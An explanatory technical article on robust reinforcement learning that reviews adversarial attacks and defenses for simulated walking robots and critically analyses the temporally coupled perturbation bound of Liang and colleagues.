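# Robust reinforcement learning against temporally coupled perturbations

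## Robust reinforcement learning and the per-step attack

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Robust reinforcement learning studies how to train agents that keep performing when their sensors, their motors or the physics around them differ from what they met in training. Much of this work models these differences as changes made by an attacker, who adds a small change (a perturbation) at every time step to lower the agent's reward. Usually, the only limit on the attacker is a cap on the size of each change.

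In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out that an attacker under such a cap can apply a strong wind toward the southeast at one step and toward the northwest at the next. A step in a simulated robot lasts a small fraction of a second, and real wind will probably keep blowing in much the same direction over that time. An agent that has prepared for instant reversals may therefore be too cautious for the wind it actually meets. Liang and colleagues call perturbations with this kind of persistence temporally coupled. Most components of the defenses against them come from the older, per-step model.

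### A walking robot as a decision problem

Researchers usually run tests on simulated robots such as Walker2d, a two-dimensional figure with two legs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its torso and legs consist of seven rigid links connected by six motorized joints, and its state is 17 numbers that give the angles and velocities of its parts. It earns reward for moving forward without falling over.

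A Markov decision process (MDP) is the mathematical form of such a task. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For the walker, an action is six numbers, one command per motor, and the simulator's physics determines P.

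A policy π is the rule, here a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Theory and training mostly use the discounted return, Σ γᵗ rₜ, in which later rewards count for less.

Training starts from a network that makes the walker flail. The agent runs many episodes with some randomness in its actions. The algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return predicted from that state, then adjusts the network to make actions that did better than predicted more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), used in most of the experiments below, keeps each adjustment small. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, which estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. The policy's weights are frozen when training ends, and the attacks considered here happen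 after that.

### Three places to attack and one budget

An observation attack adds p_t to what the agent sees. The true state does not change, so the walker's knee is where it was, but the policy responds to a false reading of it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that trusts a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

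An action attack changes the policy's commands rather than its sensor readings. The policy outputs a_t, but the motors execute a_t + p_t, where p_t is the attacker's perturbation. Imprecise motors, outside disturbances and differences between the simulator and the real machine have the same effect without an attacker.

An attacker who targets the dynamics changes the physics, either by pushing on the body, as the wind does, or by altering quantities such as mass and friction. The classical theory models this case as a robust MDP, in which the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and an opponent picks from that set. The theory usually assumes rectangularity, which means that the opponent's choice in one state and action does not restrict its choice in another.

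*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025), a survey of attacks and defenses, uses nearly the same division and adds tampering with rewards. This attack happens during training, because a trained policy no longer uses rewards.

For observations and actions the standard limit on the attacker is the per-step budget ε:

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε for every step t.

The bars denote a norm, a measure of size. Most of the experiments use the largest absolute entry of p_t, so no single reading can move by more than ε. For Walker2d, ε is usually 0.05, on readings rescaled to vary over a common range. The budget is the same at every step, regardless of earlier perturbations. An attacker can push the knee reading up by 0.05 at one step and down by 0.05 at the next, a swing of 0.10, or keep the perturbation at +0.05 for the whole episode. The formula allows both because it has no term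 linking p_t to p_{t−1}. The coupling bound adds that link by limiting the difference between the two.

Every defense of this kind depends on the choice of the permitted set. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that earlier methods, whether they perturb forces, actions or observations, assume someone has tuned the set so that the agent best prepared for all of it will also perform best in deployment. If the set contains perturbations that never occur, the agent sacrifices performance to guard against them.

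### Defense as a game

The attacker gains exactly what the agent loses, which makes the contest a two-player zero-sum game. Write J(π, ν) for the expected return when the agent plays policy π and the attacker plays ν. The agent wants the π that makes J as large as possible after the attacker has made it as small as possible:

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν).

To illustrate a solution with an invented example, suppose the walker can brace left or right, the attacker can push from either side, and the entries are the walker's returns.

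| | Push from left | Push from right |
|---|---|---|
| **Brace left** | 4000 | 2000 |
| **Brace right** | 1000 | 4000 |

A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. The walker's best response to a push from the left is to brace left. But once the walker always braces left, the attacker's best response is to push from the right. The walker then switches to bracing right, the attacker goes back to pushing from the left, and the cycle repeats forever.

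A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The game in this table has no equilibrium in fixed choices, but it has one when both players randomize. The walker braces left with probability 0.6 and the attacker pushes from the left with probability 0.4. The expected return is then 2800, and it stays at 2800 if only one player changes strategy. A walker that always braces left, its safer fixed choice, is guaranteed only 2000.

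Real policies are neural networks with thousands of weights, so nobody can write out the table. Practical methods approximate the game in different ways, and several alternate between computing each player's best response, which is the procedure that cycles above.

### The defenses of 2017 to 2022

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to push on the robot. For the walker, the push was a two-dimensional force on each foot. The walker learns for some iterations against a frozen opponent, then the walker is frozen while the opponent learns. They wanted robustness to altered physics, and reasoned that a modeling error acts like an extra force (unexpectedly high friction resembles a push against the direction of motion). The trained robots generalized better to changed mass and friction. With no opponent present,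 the best RARL walker scored 5854, compared with 5418 for the ordinary one, though on the one-legged Hopper the two methods were level.

Very strong forces make learning unstable, so the limit on the opponent's force must be chosen carefully. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) still lists a related problem, in which the opponent can converge faster than the agent and produce overly aggressive disturbances. The method remains in use despite these problems, and *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternation to aircraft control, with PPO as the optimizer.

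In 2020 Zhang and colleagues formalized attacks on observations as the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). The environment transitions from the true state s, while the policy acts on a false state ν(s) that the attacker draws from a permitted neighborhood of s. Their analysis assumes that the false state depends only on the current true state and that the attacker's rule never changes. An attacker that must stay close to its own last perturbation does not fit these assumptions unless the state is enlarged to include that perturbation. Even under these assumptions, they construct a case in which no policy that depends only on the current observation is best in every state.

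They proved that the loss of value under the worst attacker is at most a constant times the largest shift that a permitted perturbation can cause in the policy's action probabilities. With γ = 0.99, the constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest single-step reward, so the bound is informative only if perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about one percent. The bound is useful for the training method it suggests, which penalizes the policy whenever a small change in the observation produces a large change in the action.

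On Walker2d, an ordinary PPO agent had a natural return (the return with no attacker present) of about 4620. Random noise with ε = 0.05 reduced the return by 3%, to 4480, while the strongest attack with the same ε reduced it by 80%, to 914. One version of the penalty raised the attacked return to 2468 without lowering the natural return. Simply training under attack produced agents with negative returns even when nobody attacked them.

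**ATLA.** *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats a frozen policy as part of the attacker's environment. The attacker then faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are perturbations and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker without access to the policy's internals, and a projection step keeps each perturbation within the budget. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the best earlier attack had reduced an ordinary agent's return from 5687 to 268. The learned attacker reduced it to −872, and the robot ran in the wrong direction.

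Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) puts this attacker into the training loop and updates agent and attacker in turns, as RARL does. The agent still faces an MDP when a fixed attacker pushes on the body, but falsified readings make the problem partially observable, so memory of past observations becomes useful. In a small grid world, the attacker repeatedly led a memoryless policy into a trap, while a policy with an eight-state memory nearly cancelled the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their agents a recurrent network (an LSTM, which carries information from step to step). Combined with the 2020 penalty, the ATLA walker earned a return of 3239 under the worst of their attacks, against 1086 for ordinary PPO, and lost about 14% of its natural return.

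**WocaR-RL.** Training an attacker alongside the agent roughly doubles the number of simulated steps. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this by estimating the worst case instead of playing it out. Their method, worst-case-aware robust RL (WocaR-RL), trains an additional critic Q̲ toward the target

r + γ · min Q̲(s′, a′),

where the minimum runs over every action a′ that some permitted perturbation of s′ could trick the policy into taking. Known techniques for bounding the outputs of a neural network give a slightly too large set of such actions, so that the target errs on the pessimistic side. The agent then learns to score well on the ordinary critic and the pessimistic one together, and a penalty keeps its actions steady in the states where a wrong action costs most. On Walker2d it earned 20% more under the strongest attack than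 PA-ATLA, a refinement of ATLA with a more efficient attacker, for about half the samples and half the running time. The PA-ATLA walker had learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting to its particular attacker; the WocaR-RL walker lowered its body.

**PR-MDP and NR-MDP.** Tessler and colleagues introduced two models of attacks on actions in 2019. According to *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability in the probabilistic version (PR-MDP), while the noisy version (NR-MDP) blends the two actions, so that the motors execute (1 − α)a + αa′ for a fixed weight α. In both, agent and attacker train together. Neither model's limit is defined as a norm, but the blend implies one: if motor commands run from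 −1 to 1, a weight of 0.1 can move a command by at most 0.2. PR-MDP limits how often the attacker acts, but lets it choose even the most extreme action when it does. In both models, the limit at each step does not depend on the previous step. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) mentions the practical advantage that perturbing the commanded action requires no access to the simulator's internals.

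### Per-step defense in 2025

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) retested most of the observation defenses side by side and added a new one, VALT. VALT derives the attacker from the agent's own critic, giving more probability to false observations that lead to lower value, so the attacker needs no separate training. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and learns from far fewer simulated steps than PPO. Each trained agent faced eight attacks, four of them learned. The table gives the natural return and the lowest average return under any of the eight.

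| Method | Walker2d, natural | Walker2d, worst | Ant, natural | Ant, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defense | 3895 | 540 | 5628 | −404 |
| PPO with the 2020 penalty | 4323 | 281 | 5543 | 3196 |
| ATLA | 3948 | 2359 | 5433 | 2408 |
| WocaR-RL | 4579 | 3791 | 5501 | −637 |
| SAC with the 2020 penalty | 5840 | 5180 | 6790 | 68 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5604 | 4981 | 6719 | 2757 |

Defenses have improved on the walker, where the best agents now keep close to 90% of their natural return under the worst attack tried. The Ant results are less encouraging, because the plain penalty from 2020 still has the highest worst-case score and WocaR-RL does worse than no defense at all. No method leads on both robots. Scores also vary widely between episodes (the VALT-SOFT walker's score of 4981 has a standard deviation of about 1570), so the gap between the top two walkers is weak evidence that one is better.

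The walker in the second row kept a return of nearly 4000 or more under six of the eight attacks, including two learned ones, but fell below 300 against two attackers trained with SAC instead of PPO. It would have seemed robust if tested against only the first six. Every attacked return in this literature, including those for coupled attacks, measures performance only against the attacks tested, so the true worst case may be lower.

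Nie and colleagues remark that attacks on actions have had less attention. Their method extends the pessimistic critic from observations to actions. The target takes the minimum of the critic over all a′ + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and they prove that repeated updates converge to the policy's value under its worst attacker. They describe the resulting perturbations as planned and correlated over time. This is right in the sense that the worst attacker looks ahead to the end of the episode, but its perturbations don't have to be consistent from one step to the next. It can reverse the perturbation at every step if that makes the attack more effective, as can all eight attacks in the comparison by Nakanishi and colleagues.

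## The limit on how fast a perturbation may change

To rule out instant reversals, Liang and colleagues keep the per-step budget and add a second limit, on the difference between one perturbation and the next. Their attacker must satisfy

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄ for every step t.

The number ε̄ ("epsilon bar") is the coupling bound. An attack that stays within both limits is coupled, and one that stays within only the first is uncoupled. A 2023 workshop version of the work, *Adapting Robust Reinforcement Learning to Handle Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, described the same coupling between consecutive steps.

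Liang and colleagues write the second condition in terms of true and false observations, as ‖s_t − s̃_t − (s_{t+1} − s̃_{t+1})‖ ≤ ε̄, where s̃_t = s_t + p_t is the observation the policy receives. Since s_t − s̃_t = −p_t, the true states cancel, leaving only the two perturbations. The walker's knee may therefore swing at any speed, as long as the error in its reading changes slowly. The definition for attacks on actions is the same, with commanded and executed actions in place of true and false observations.

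If an attacker falsifies only two readings, each perturbation is a point in a plane. The per-step budget is a large ball of radius ε around zero. The coupling bound is a small ball of radius ε̄ around the last perturbation, and the next perturbation must lie where the two overlap. Well inside the large ball, the attacker can move equally far in every direction. At the edge, the large ball cuts off part of the small one, so the attacker can only stay put, move along the edge or turn back. After each step the small ball moves to the new perturbation, so the permitted choices depend on what the attacker did before.

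When the norm is the largest absolute entry, both balls are boxes and each reading has its own limits. With ε = 0.05 and ε̄ = 0.01, a reading that is currently 0.03 too high can be between 0.02 and 0.04 too high at the next step, and one that is 0.05 too high can be between 0.04 and 0.05 too high. These limits don't depend on the errors in the walker's other 16 readings, so the attacker can keep the error in the knee reading at its limit while slowly reversing the error in the hip reading.

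### From a constant offset to an unrestricted attack

Setting ε̄ = 0 forces p_{t+1} = p_t at every step, so the attacker picks one perturbation at the start and keeps it for the whole episode. A constant offset to observations resembles a badly calibrated sensor, such as a knee sensor that always reads 0.05 too high, and a constant offset to actions resembles a motor with a constant bias.

At the other extreme, a large enough ε̄ has no effect. By the triangle inequality, the size of a difference is at most the sum of the two sizes:

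‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ‖p_{t+1}‖ + ‖p_t‖ ≤ ε + ε = 2ε.

When ε̄ is at least 2ε, every sequence within the per-step budget also satisfies the coupling bound, so the attack is uncoupled. Any smaller ε̄ rules out a jump from +ε to −ε, which has size 2ε. Liang and colleagues conclude that their definition generalizes the per-step model.

Their usual choice is ε̄ = ε/5. A full reversal, from ε to −ε, is a change of 2ε, so it takes at least 2ε ÷ (ε/5) = 10 steps. On Walker2d, the error in a reading would go from 0.05 to 0.04, then 0.03, and so on down to −0.05. In some smaller environments they use ε/10, which doubles the minimum to 20 steps. They report that their trained agents' final performance differs by no more than 5% between the two values.

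One step of Walker2d lasts 0.008 seconds of simulated time, so the attacker can turn a full push southeast into a full push northwest in ten steps, or 0.08 seconds. The usual setting rules out one-step reversals but still permits disturbances that change much faster than real wind, which is the example Liang and colleagues use to motivate it. They chose ε̄ based on how well the attacker trained, aiming for a bound that would strengthen the attack rather than hinder it. To protect against a particular disturbance, a designer would need to measure how quickly it changes and set ε̄ accordingly.

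### A slow change is not the same as a correlated one

Liang and colleagues introduce the coupling bound to capture the correlation of real perturbations over time. But correlation is a statistical property of a whole sequence, while the bound limits each single change, so a sequence can meet the bound without being correlated or be correlated without meeting the bound. The table shows four invented sequences of perturbations to one reading, with ε = 0.05 and ε̄ = 0.01. Its third column gives the correlation between each perturbation and the next, on a scale from −1 to 1.

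| Perturbation | Largest change in one step | Correlation with the next step | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between +0.005 and −0.005 | 0.01 | −1 | yes |
| Independent random draws between −0.005 and +0.005 | at most 0.01 | 0 | yes |
| Moves from +0.05 to −0.05 and back in steps of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.94 | yes |
| Stays at +0.05 for 100 steps, then at −0.05 for 100 steps, and repeats | 0.10 | 0.98 | no |

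The only sequence in the table that the coupling bound forbids is the most strongly correlated one. It resembles a wind that blows steadily and then suddenly turns, which a robot could plausibly meet when it walks out from behind a wall. The bound also permits uncorrelated noise, as long as the noise is small. The attacker can reverse any perturbation of size ε̄/2 or less at every step. At ε̄ = ε/5, ε̄/2 is a tenth of the per-step budget, and the attacker can add an alternating perturbation of this size to a constant offset, for example by switching between 0.05 and 0.04.

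Under the bound, if an agent knew the current perturbation exactly, it would know the next one to within ε̄, even against the worst attacker. A high correlation doesn't guarantee this, because it only describes what happens on average.

### Two variants of the bound

The basic definition limits only the change from one perturbation to the next. Liang and colleagues also tested their agents against an attacker with a longer memory, applying the coupling bound to the mean of the last ten perturbations. They give no formula, but presumably the new perturbation must lie within ε̄ of this mean.

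On that reading, the variant slows lasting shifts but makes rapid jitter easier. Suppose ε̄ = ε/5 and the attacker has spent ten steps at +ε. Reaching −ε then takes a little over fifty steps, compared with ten under the basic definition, because the mean trails behind the newest perturbation. However, a perturbation can alternate between +ε̄ and −ε̄, because the mean of any ten consecutive values is zero. Each change is then 2ε̄, twice what the basic definition allows.

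Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, let the coupling bound change during the episode. Their paper is about agents that must keep a safety cost low while they earn reward. Its attacker on observations obeys

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄_t, with ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α‖p_{t−1}‖,

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. At each step the bound grows in proportion to the size of the previous perturbation. Since a size is never negative, the bound can never shrink. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

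ε̄_t = ε̄_0 + α(‖p_0‖ + ‖p_1‖ + … + ‖p_{t−1}‖),

so the bound depends on the total size of all perturbations so far. If the attacker uses the full per-step budget throughout, the bound grows by αε per step and reaches 2ε after at most 2/α steps. With α = 0.1, for example, the coupling has disappeared after 20 steps, and from then on only the per-step budget limits the attacker.

Xu and colleagues want to model attacks that intensify over time, such as a laser that shines into a car's camera with increasing strength until the car steers into oncoming traffic. A fixed coupling bound already permits such attacks, because a perturbation can grow by ε̄ at every step until it reaches ε. The growing bound also permits abrupt changes late in the episode, including full reversals, although Xu and colleagues say their constraint excludes abrupt changes of direction.

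In Xu and colleagues' appendix, the attacker improves a false observation in several small steps, and after each one it moves the result back into a ball of radius ε̄_t around the true state. Because the ball is centered on the true state rather than the previous perturbation, the procedure limits the size of p_t but lets it reverse from one time step to the next. If they ran their experiments with this procedure as written, their attacker is more like a per-step attacker with a growing budget than a coupled one.

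Other work instead limits how much the environment's physical parameters may change per step, using a drift bound L, or limits the total disturbance over a window or a whole trajectory.

### PA-AD: choosing the action first and the observation second

Once the permitted attacks are defined, a strong one still has to be found. For attacks on observations, Liang and colleagues adapt the attacker PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) designed for the per-step model in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*.

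PA-AD relies on the fact that a false observation harms the agent only by changing its action. The Ant robot has 111 readings but only eight motor commands, so searching for a harmful action is a much smaller problem than searching for a harmful set of readings. PA-AD therefore uses a director, which chooses how to mislead the policy, and an actor, which turns this choice into a change in the observation. For robots with continuous motor commands, one step of the attack works as follows.

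1. The director, a neural network, receives the true state s_t and outputs a target action â.
2. The actor searches all observations s̃ within ε of s_t for the one that brings the policy's action closest to the target, which means that it minimizes ‖π(s̃) − â‖.
3. The agent acts on s̃ and earns the reward r_t.
4. The director receives −r_t as its own reward and updates its network, as the ATLA attacker does.

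Only the director learns. Unlike the ATLA attacker, the actor needs the weights of the agent's policy, because it solves a new optimization problem at every step. This restricts an outside attacker, but not a designer who is testing or training their own agent.

The smaller search helps most when there are many readings. Sun and colleagues compared the two learned attackers on ordinary PPO agents under the same per-step budgets. On Walker2d, PA-AD reduced the return from 4472 to 804, while the ATLA attacker reduced it to 1086. On Ant, PA-AD reduced the return to −2580 and the ATLA attacker to −872. The ATLA attacker was stronger on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with 17 readings, where it reduced the return to −660 and PA-AD reduced it to −356. For an agent that plays the video game Pong from the screen image, PA-AD lowered the score from 21 to −21, the worst possible, while changing pixels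 by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the same number of training steps, the ATLA attacker had only lowered the score to 20.

PA-AD also exposed weaknesses in defended agents. The ATLA walker's return fell from 3239 under the worst of the earlier attacks to 1224 under PA-AD.

Sun and colleagues proved that PA-AD can in principle find the strongest attack. In the version for policies that choose actions at random, the actor pushes the action probabilities as far as the budget allows in the direction the director chooses. Pushing the probabilities in a single state along that direction either steadily raises or steadily lowers the agent's value, so if the direction is harmful, the largest push does at least as much harm as any smaller one. The best director, combined with this actor, therefore produces an optimal attack.

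The proof assumes that the attacker can choose the perturbation in each state separately, which a coupled attacker cannot do. Suppose the walker would take the same wrong step if its knee reading were 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. Without coupling, it does not matter which error the actor picks. With ε̄ = 0.01, the attacker needs ten steps to get from one error to the other, so the choice affects what it can do next. The director cannot influence this choice because it only specifies the target action. Pushing as far as possible toward that action can also be a mistake if it leaves the attacker far from the perturbation it will need a few steps later. Liang and colleagues do not extend the optimality proof to coupled attacks, and their coupled PA-AD may be weaker than the strongest attack the two limits permit.

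### Attacking the actions, or both at once

The action attacker of Liang and colleagues is a simpler neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation with one number per motor. It learns from the same reward as the director in PA-AD but needs no separate actor, because the perturbation is already in the action space.

Liang and colleagues found that this attacker lowers returns more than the random noise that Tessler and colleagues had used in 2019. Some of that noise was Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which varies randomly but tends to return toward zero, so its values at nearby steps are similar. Robustness tests therefore included perturbations correlated over time before anyone defined coupled attacks. Unlike this noise, a learned attacker can choose the timing and direction of its perturbations.

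The mixed attacker changes observations and actions in the same step. Sun and colleagues suggested in their 2021 appendix that a single director could steer several actors, and Liang and colleagues built such an attacker. Its director outputs one direction. One function converts that direction into a false observation, and another converts it into a change in the motor commands. The director's task therefore stays as small as in PA-AD, but the attacker cannot plan the two perturbations independently.

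The published pseudocode does not make clear how the two perturbations combine. Within one step, the policy acts on the false observation and the environment advances. The policy then chooses a second action from the true observation, and the attacker changes that action before the environment executes it. If the attacks are meant to compound, the attacker should change the action the policy chose from the false observation.

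### How to enforce the coupling bound

Liang and colleagues say that both ε and ε̄ limit their attacker's choices. They also describe a schedule that raises both limits from zero to their final values over the first half of training, which for Walker2d is the first five million of ten million steps. But the pseudocode for their three attackers contains no step that enforces either limit.

For attacks on actions, a simple method is available. When the norm is the largest absolute entry, the attacker can move each entry of its proposed perturbation to the nearest value between

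max(−ε, p_{t−1} − ε̄) and min(ε, p_{t−1} + ε̄),

where p_{t−1} stands for the previous value of the same entry. The result always satisfies both limits.

PA-AD can enforce this limit in more than one way. The actor could search only the observations that satisfy both limits and find the best one for the director's target. It could also search the whole ball of radius ε and correct the result afterward, which is easier to program but may produce an observation that barely affects the policy. Limiting how fast the director's target changes would not work, because very different false observations can lead to similar actions. The first two methods follow the definition but can produce attacks of different strength, so returns under attack may not be comparable between implementations.

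In the pseudocode, the attacker's network receives the state s_t but not its own last perturbation, which determines what it may do next. A straightforward remedy is to give it the pair (s_t, p_{t−1}), the enlarged state mentioned in connection with the SA-MDP. For the walker, this increases the input from 17 numbers to 34 when the attack is on observations, and to 23 when it is on actions. Against a policy without memory, the attacker's problem is then an ordinary MDP, as in ATLA. Liang and colleagues do give both agents and attackers a recurrent network with 64 hidden units, which could approximately track past perturbations. It cannot track them exactly during training, because the attacker's outputs are then partly random.

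The definition also doesn't specify how to treat the first step, because p_0 has no earlier perturbation to stay close to. If the attacker may choose p_0 freely, it can start at full strength, and ε̄ = 0 gives the constant offset described above. If an implementation sets the missing perturbation to zero, an attacker with ε̄ = ε/5 needs five steps to reach full strength, and one with ε̄ = 0 can never attack. This choice matters little in an episode of 1000 steps at the usual setting, but it would distort any comparison that includes values of ε̄ close to zero.

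## Whether a coupled attacker can do more damage than an uncoupled one

The strongest coupled attack on a given policy can never do more damage than the strongest uncoupled one, because the coupling bound only takes options away from the attacker. Liang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the bound can make an attack stronger, and Xu and colleagues repeat the claim in 2026. The reported results come from trained attackers, and a trained coupled attacker sometimes does more damage than a trained uncoupled one.

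### Three meanings of "independent"

Papers on coupled attacks usually contrast them with perturbations that are "independent" across time. "Independent" can describe random noise, attacks computed one step at a time, or an attacker who plans ahead and is limited only by the per-step budget.

Random noise is a weak test of robustness. Each perturbation is independent of the state and the previous perturbation, so successive perturbations largely cancel out. In the 2020 tests on Walker2d, random noise did far less damage than the strongest attack with the same budget.

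A one-step attack looks at the state and picks the perturbation that does the most immediate harm. Suppose an attacker can either shorten the walker's stride, which loses it 2 points of reward now, or tilt its torso slightly, which doesn't reduce the reward now but makes it fall 30 steps later. A one-step attack would shorten the stride. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in a simulated football game. Under attacks that used only the current image, the player with the ball often lost control of it. Under the paper's own attack, which takes past steps and future reward into account, the player tended to pass to opponents, who could then score.

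Far-sighted attackers such as the ATLA attacker and PA-AD learn from the agent's reward over the whole episode. They are allowed to reverse a perturbation at every step, but they can also hold a steady offset throughout if that does the most harm.

Liang and colleagues argue intuitively that coupled attacks should be stronger, because it is harder for a robot to keep its balance against a steady push than against pushes that alternate between left and right. This is plausible for many robots, but an uncoupled attacker can use either kind of push. The intuition shows that coupled attacks can beat random noise, but not that they can beat an uncoupled attacker that plans ahead.

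### Steady and alternating pushes on a simple system

How much an attacker loses by having to change its perturbation slowly depends on the system under attack. A system with a single number as its state is enough to show this. Let x be the distance by which a robot has drifted to one side of its path. At every step the policy steers back by 5% of that distance, and the wind adds a push w of size at most 1:

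x_{t+1} = 0.95x_t + w_t, with |w_t| ≤ 1.

If the wind always pushes with w = 1, the drift grows until the steering cancels the push at x = 20, the solution of x = 0.95x + 1. If the push alternates between +1 and −1, each push undoes most of the one before, and x ends up switching between about +0.5 and −0.5 (±1/1.95). If the sign of each push is random, x averages zero and its variance v satisfies v = 0.95²v + 1, so v ≈ 10.3 and the standard deviation is about 3.2. All three patterns use the full budget at every step, but the steady push moves the robot about 40 times as far as the alternating one.

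A coupling bound of 0.2 barely weakens the attacker here. It can still apply a constant w = 1, and if it has to start from zero, it reaches full strength in five steps.

Now suppose the policy overcorrects, steering back by 195% of the distance, so that the robot lands almost as far away on the other side. The coefficient becomes −0.95:

x_{t+1} = −0.95x_t + w_t.

The steady push is now the less effective of the two patterns. It moves the robot by only about 0.5, because each overshoot works against the next push. A push that alternates in time with the overshoots moves the robot out to 20.

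In this system the coupling bound is a severe restriction. A push that alternates between +a and −a changes by 2a at every step, so under a bound of 0.2 its amplitude can be at most 0.1 and its effect at most 0.1 × 20 = 2. The attacker can improve on this slightly by alternating between 1 and 0.8, which adds a steady push of 0.9 and raises the drift to 2.46. No permitted sequence does better. To see this, number the pushes backwards from the latest, w₀, and write out the drift after a long time:

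x = w₀ − 0.95w₁ + 0.95²w₂ − …

Adding 0.95x to both sides turns the pushes into differences between neighboring pushes:

1.95x = w₀ + 0.95(w₀ − w₁) − 0.95²(w₁ − w₂) + …

The first term is at most 1 and each difference is at most 0.2, so the right-hand side is at most 1 + 0.2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8. Dividing by 1.95 gives 2.46.

| Pushes | Drift when the policy steers gently (0.95) | Drift when it overcorrects (−0.95) |
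|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 0.5 |
| Random signs (standard deviation) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Alternating | 0.5 | 20 |
| Strongest with changes of at most 0.2 | 20 | 2.46 |

Both columns use the same robot and wind and differ only in the policy, so the effect of a coupling bound depends on the robot and the policy together.

The example also shows that an attacker can produce correlated pushes without planning ahead. An attacker that chooses each push separately, only to maximize the drift at the next step, will push steadily against the gentle policy and alternate against the overcorrecting one, reaching 20 both times. Looking one step ahead is enough in a system this simple, but not in the case of the tilted walker, whose fall comes much later.

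On Walker2d, the usual bound of ε/5 lets the attacker swing from ε to −ε and back about six times per second. The walker probably strides and falls more slowly than that. If so, the bound still permits most of the pushes that could topple it, and the strongest coupled and uncoupled attacks on its motors may do nearly equal damage. Attacks on observations are harder to judge, but quick reversals may do more damage there because the policy responds to each false reading at once, and a neural network can respond very differently to two similar readings.

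### The true worst case under coupling is never lower

Take any fixed policy π. Let U be the set of uncoupled attackers and C the set of coupled ones. Every attacker in C also meets the per-step budget, so C is a subset of U. It follows that

min over ν in U of J(π, ν) ≤ min over ν in C of J(π, ν),

because the attacker that achieves the minimum on the right also belongs to U. An uncoupled attacker can do at least as much damage simply by copying it. The inequality holds whatever the policy, whether or not it has memory, and for attacks on observations, actions or both.

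The two sides are equal when one of the strongest attacks changes slowly, as with the gentle policy above, but they can differ greatly, as with the overcorrecting policy.

The same reasoning applies to any two values of the coupling bound. Everything the attacker may do at ε̄ = 0.02 it may also do at ε̄ = 0.05, so the true worst-case return of a fixed policy cannot rise as the bound loosens.

Learned attackers may not follow this curve, because training may stop short of the strongest attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that a policy earns 2500 under a learned uncoupled attacker and 2000 under a learned coupled one. The uncoupled attacker missed an attack that was available to it, so the policy's worst-case return without coupling is also 2000 or less, and the gap doesn't show that coupling is more dangerous. A table of such results would be more accurate if it gave the lower of the two figures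 as the return under uncoupled attack.

### Does a smaller search space help the attacker?

Liang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that a smaller search space can strengthen the attacker if it still contains the optimal attack, because the attacker has fewer choices to explore at each step. This is compatible with the proof. If the coupled set contains the optimal attack, the worst coupled and uncoupled attacks do equal damage, and any advantage of coupling must come from the attack being easier to learn.

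The drifting robot suggests how coupling could make learning easier for the attacker. At the start of training, an attacker tries perturbations more or less at random, and an algorithm such as PPO draws fresh randomness at every step. Against the gentle policy, pushes with random signs produce a drift with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the attacker almost never sees the robot move 10 units off its path. If the push instead moves up or down by 0.2 at random, staying where it is whenever the move would take it past 1 in size, the standard deviation rises to about 9.4, even though the average push is weaker. An attacker that explores this way often produces large drifts and can learn from them.

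Against the overcorrecting policy, the same restriction hurts the attacker. The restricted attacker can never produce a drift above 2.46, which is less than random signs typically produce. So Liang and colleagues' reply holds when the system accumulates steady pushes, but fails when the best attack relies on quick reversals.

Their test of different coupling bounds fits this explanation. They trained attackers to perturb observations under a range of values of ε̄, then used them against two already trained agents, one trained with WocaR-RL and one with their own method, GRAD. Values close to zero weakened the attacker by restricting it too much. The WocaR-RL agent did worst near ε̄ = 0.02, and its return recovered as the bound loosened further. The GRAD agent's return stayed fairly steady.

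Liang and colleagues conclude that temporal coupling exposes a weakness in the older defense. The agent does have a weakness, since an attack within the budget exploited it. But the recovery cannot be real robustness. The attack found at 0.02 was still permitted at every larger value, so the true worst-case return could not have risen. The measured return rose because the trained attackers fell further short of the best permitted attack as more attacks were allowed.

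Tuning ε̄ to the attacker's training results may also have favored the coupled attacker, because an uncoupled attacker has no such setting to tune.

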